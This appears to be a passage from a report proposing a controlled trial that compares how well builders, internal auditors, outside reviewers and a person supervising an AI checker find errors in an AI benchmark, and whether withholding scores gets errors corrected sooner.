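A controlled trial could answer much of this. An organizer would plant 80 errors in an unpublished test and give identical copies to its builders, a measurement team, internal auditors, outside reviewers, and a person supervising an AI checker. Half the errors would make a model look weaker and half would make it look stronger. The errors would span the tasks, environment, grader, analysis code and table of results. Each team would have 80 working hours.

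Extra teams of internal auditors and outside reviewers would get only what the organisation normally publishes. Comparing them with the teams that see everything would separate the effect of independence from the effect of access, which are nearly always mixed together in real cases.

One team per arrangement would not be enough, because a good result might only mean that the team had good people. Three teams in each of the seven conditions would need 1,680 hours, about four times what engineers spent on the last round of checks for SWE-Bench Pro V2. Few organisations have three measurement teams, so several organisations would have to take part.

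If the keeper planted errors in the test, the builders would have an unfair advantage because they remember the original version. Planting errors also wouldn't test whether builders notice their own mistaken assumptions. The keeper should instead collect every real error that any team reports, have people judge the reports without knowing which team submitted them, and count how many of the confirmed errors each team found.

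The trial could also examine whether the power to withhold a result helps a checker get errors corrected. The test's owner would receive the confirmed error reports without the finders' names. For a random half of the reports, the score would stay unpublished until the owner had answered. If the owner corrected the errors in that half sooner or more often, that would be direct evidence for giving a checker this power.

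If outside reviewers found more of the errors that make results look too good than internal auditors with the same access, organisations would have a good reason to pay for independent review. If the two groups did equally well and both did much better than teams with only public material, the money would be better spent on giving auditors access to internal files.
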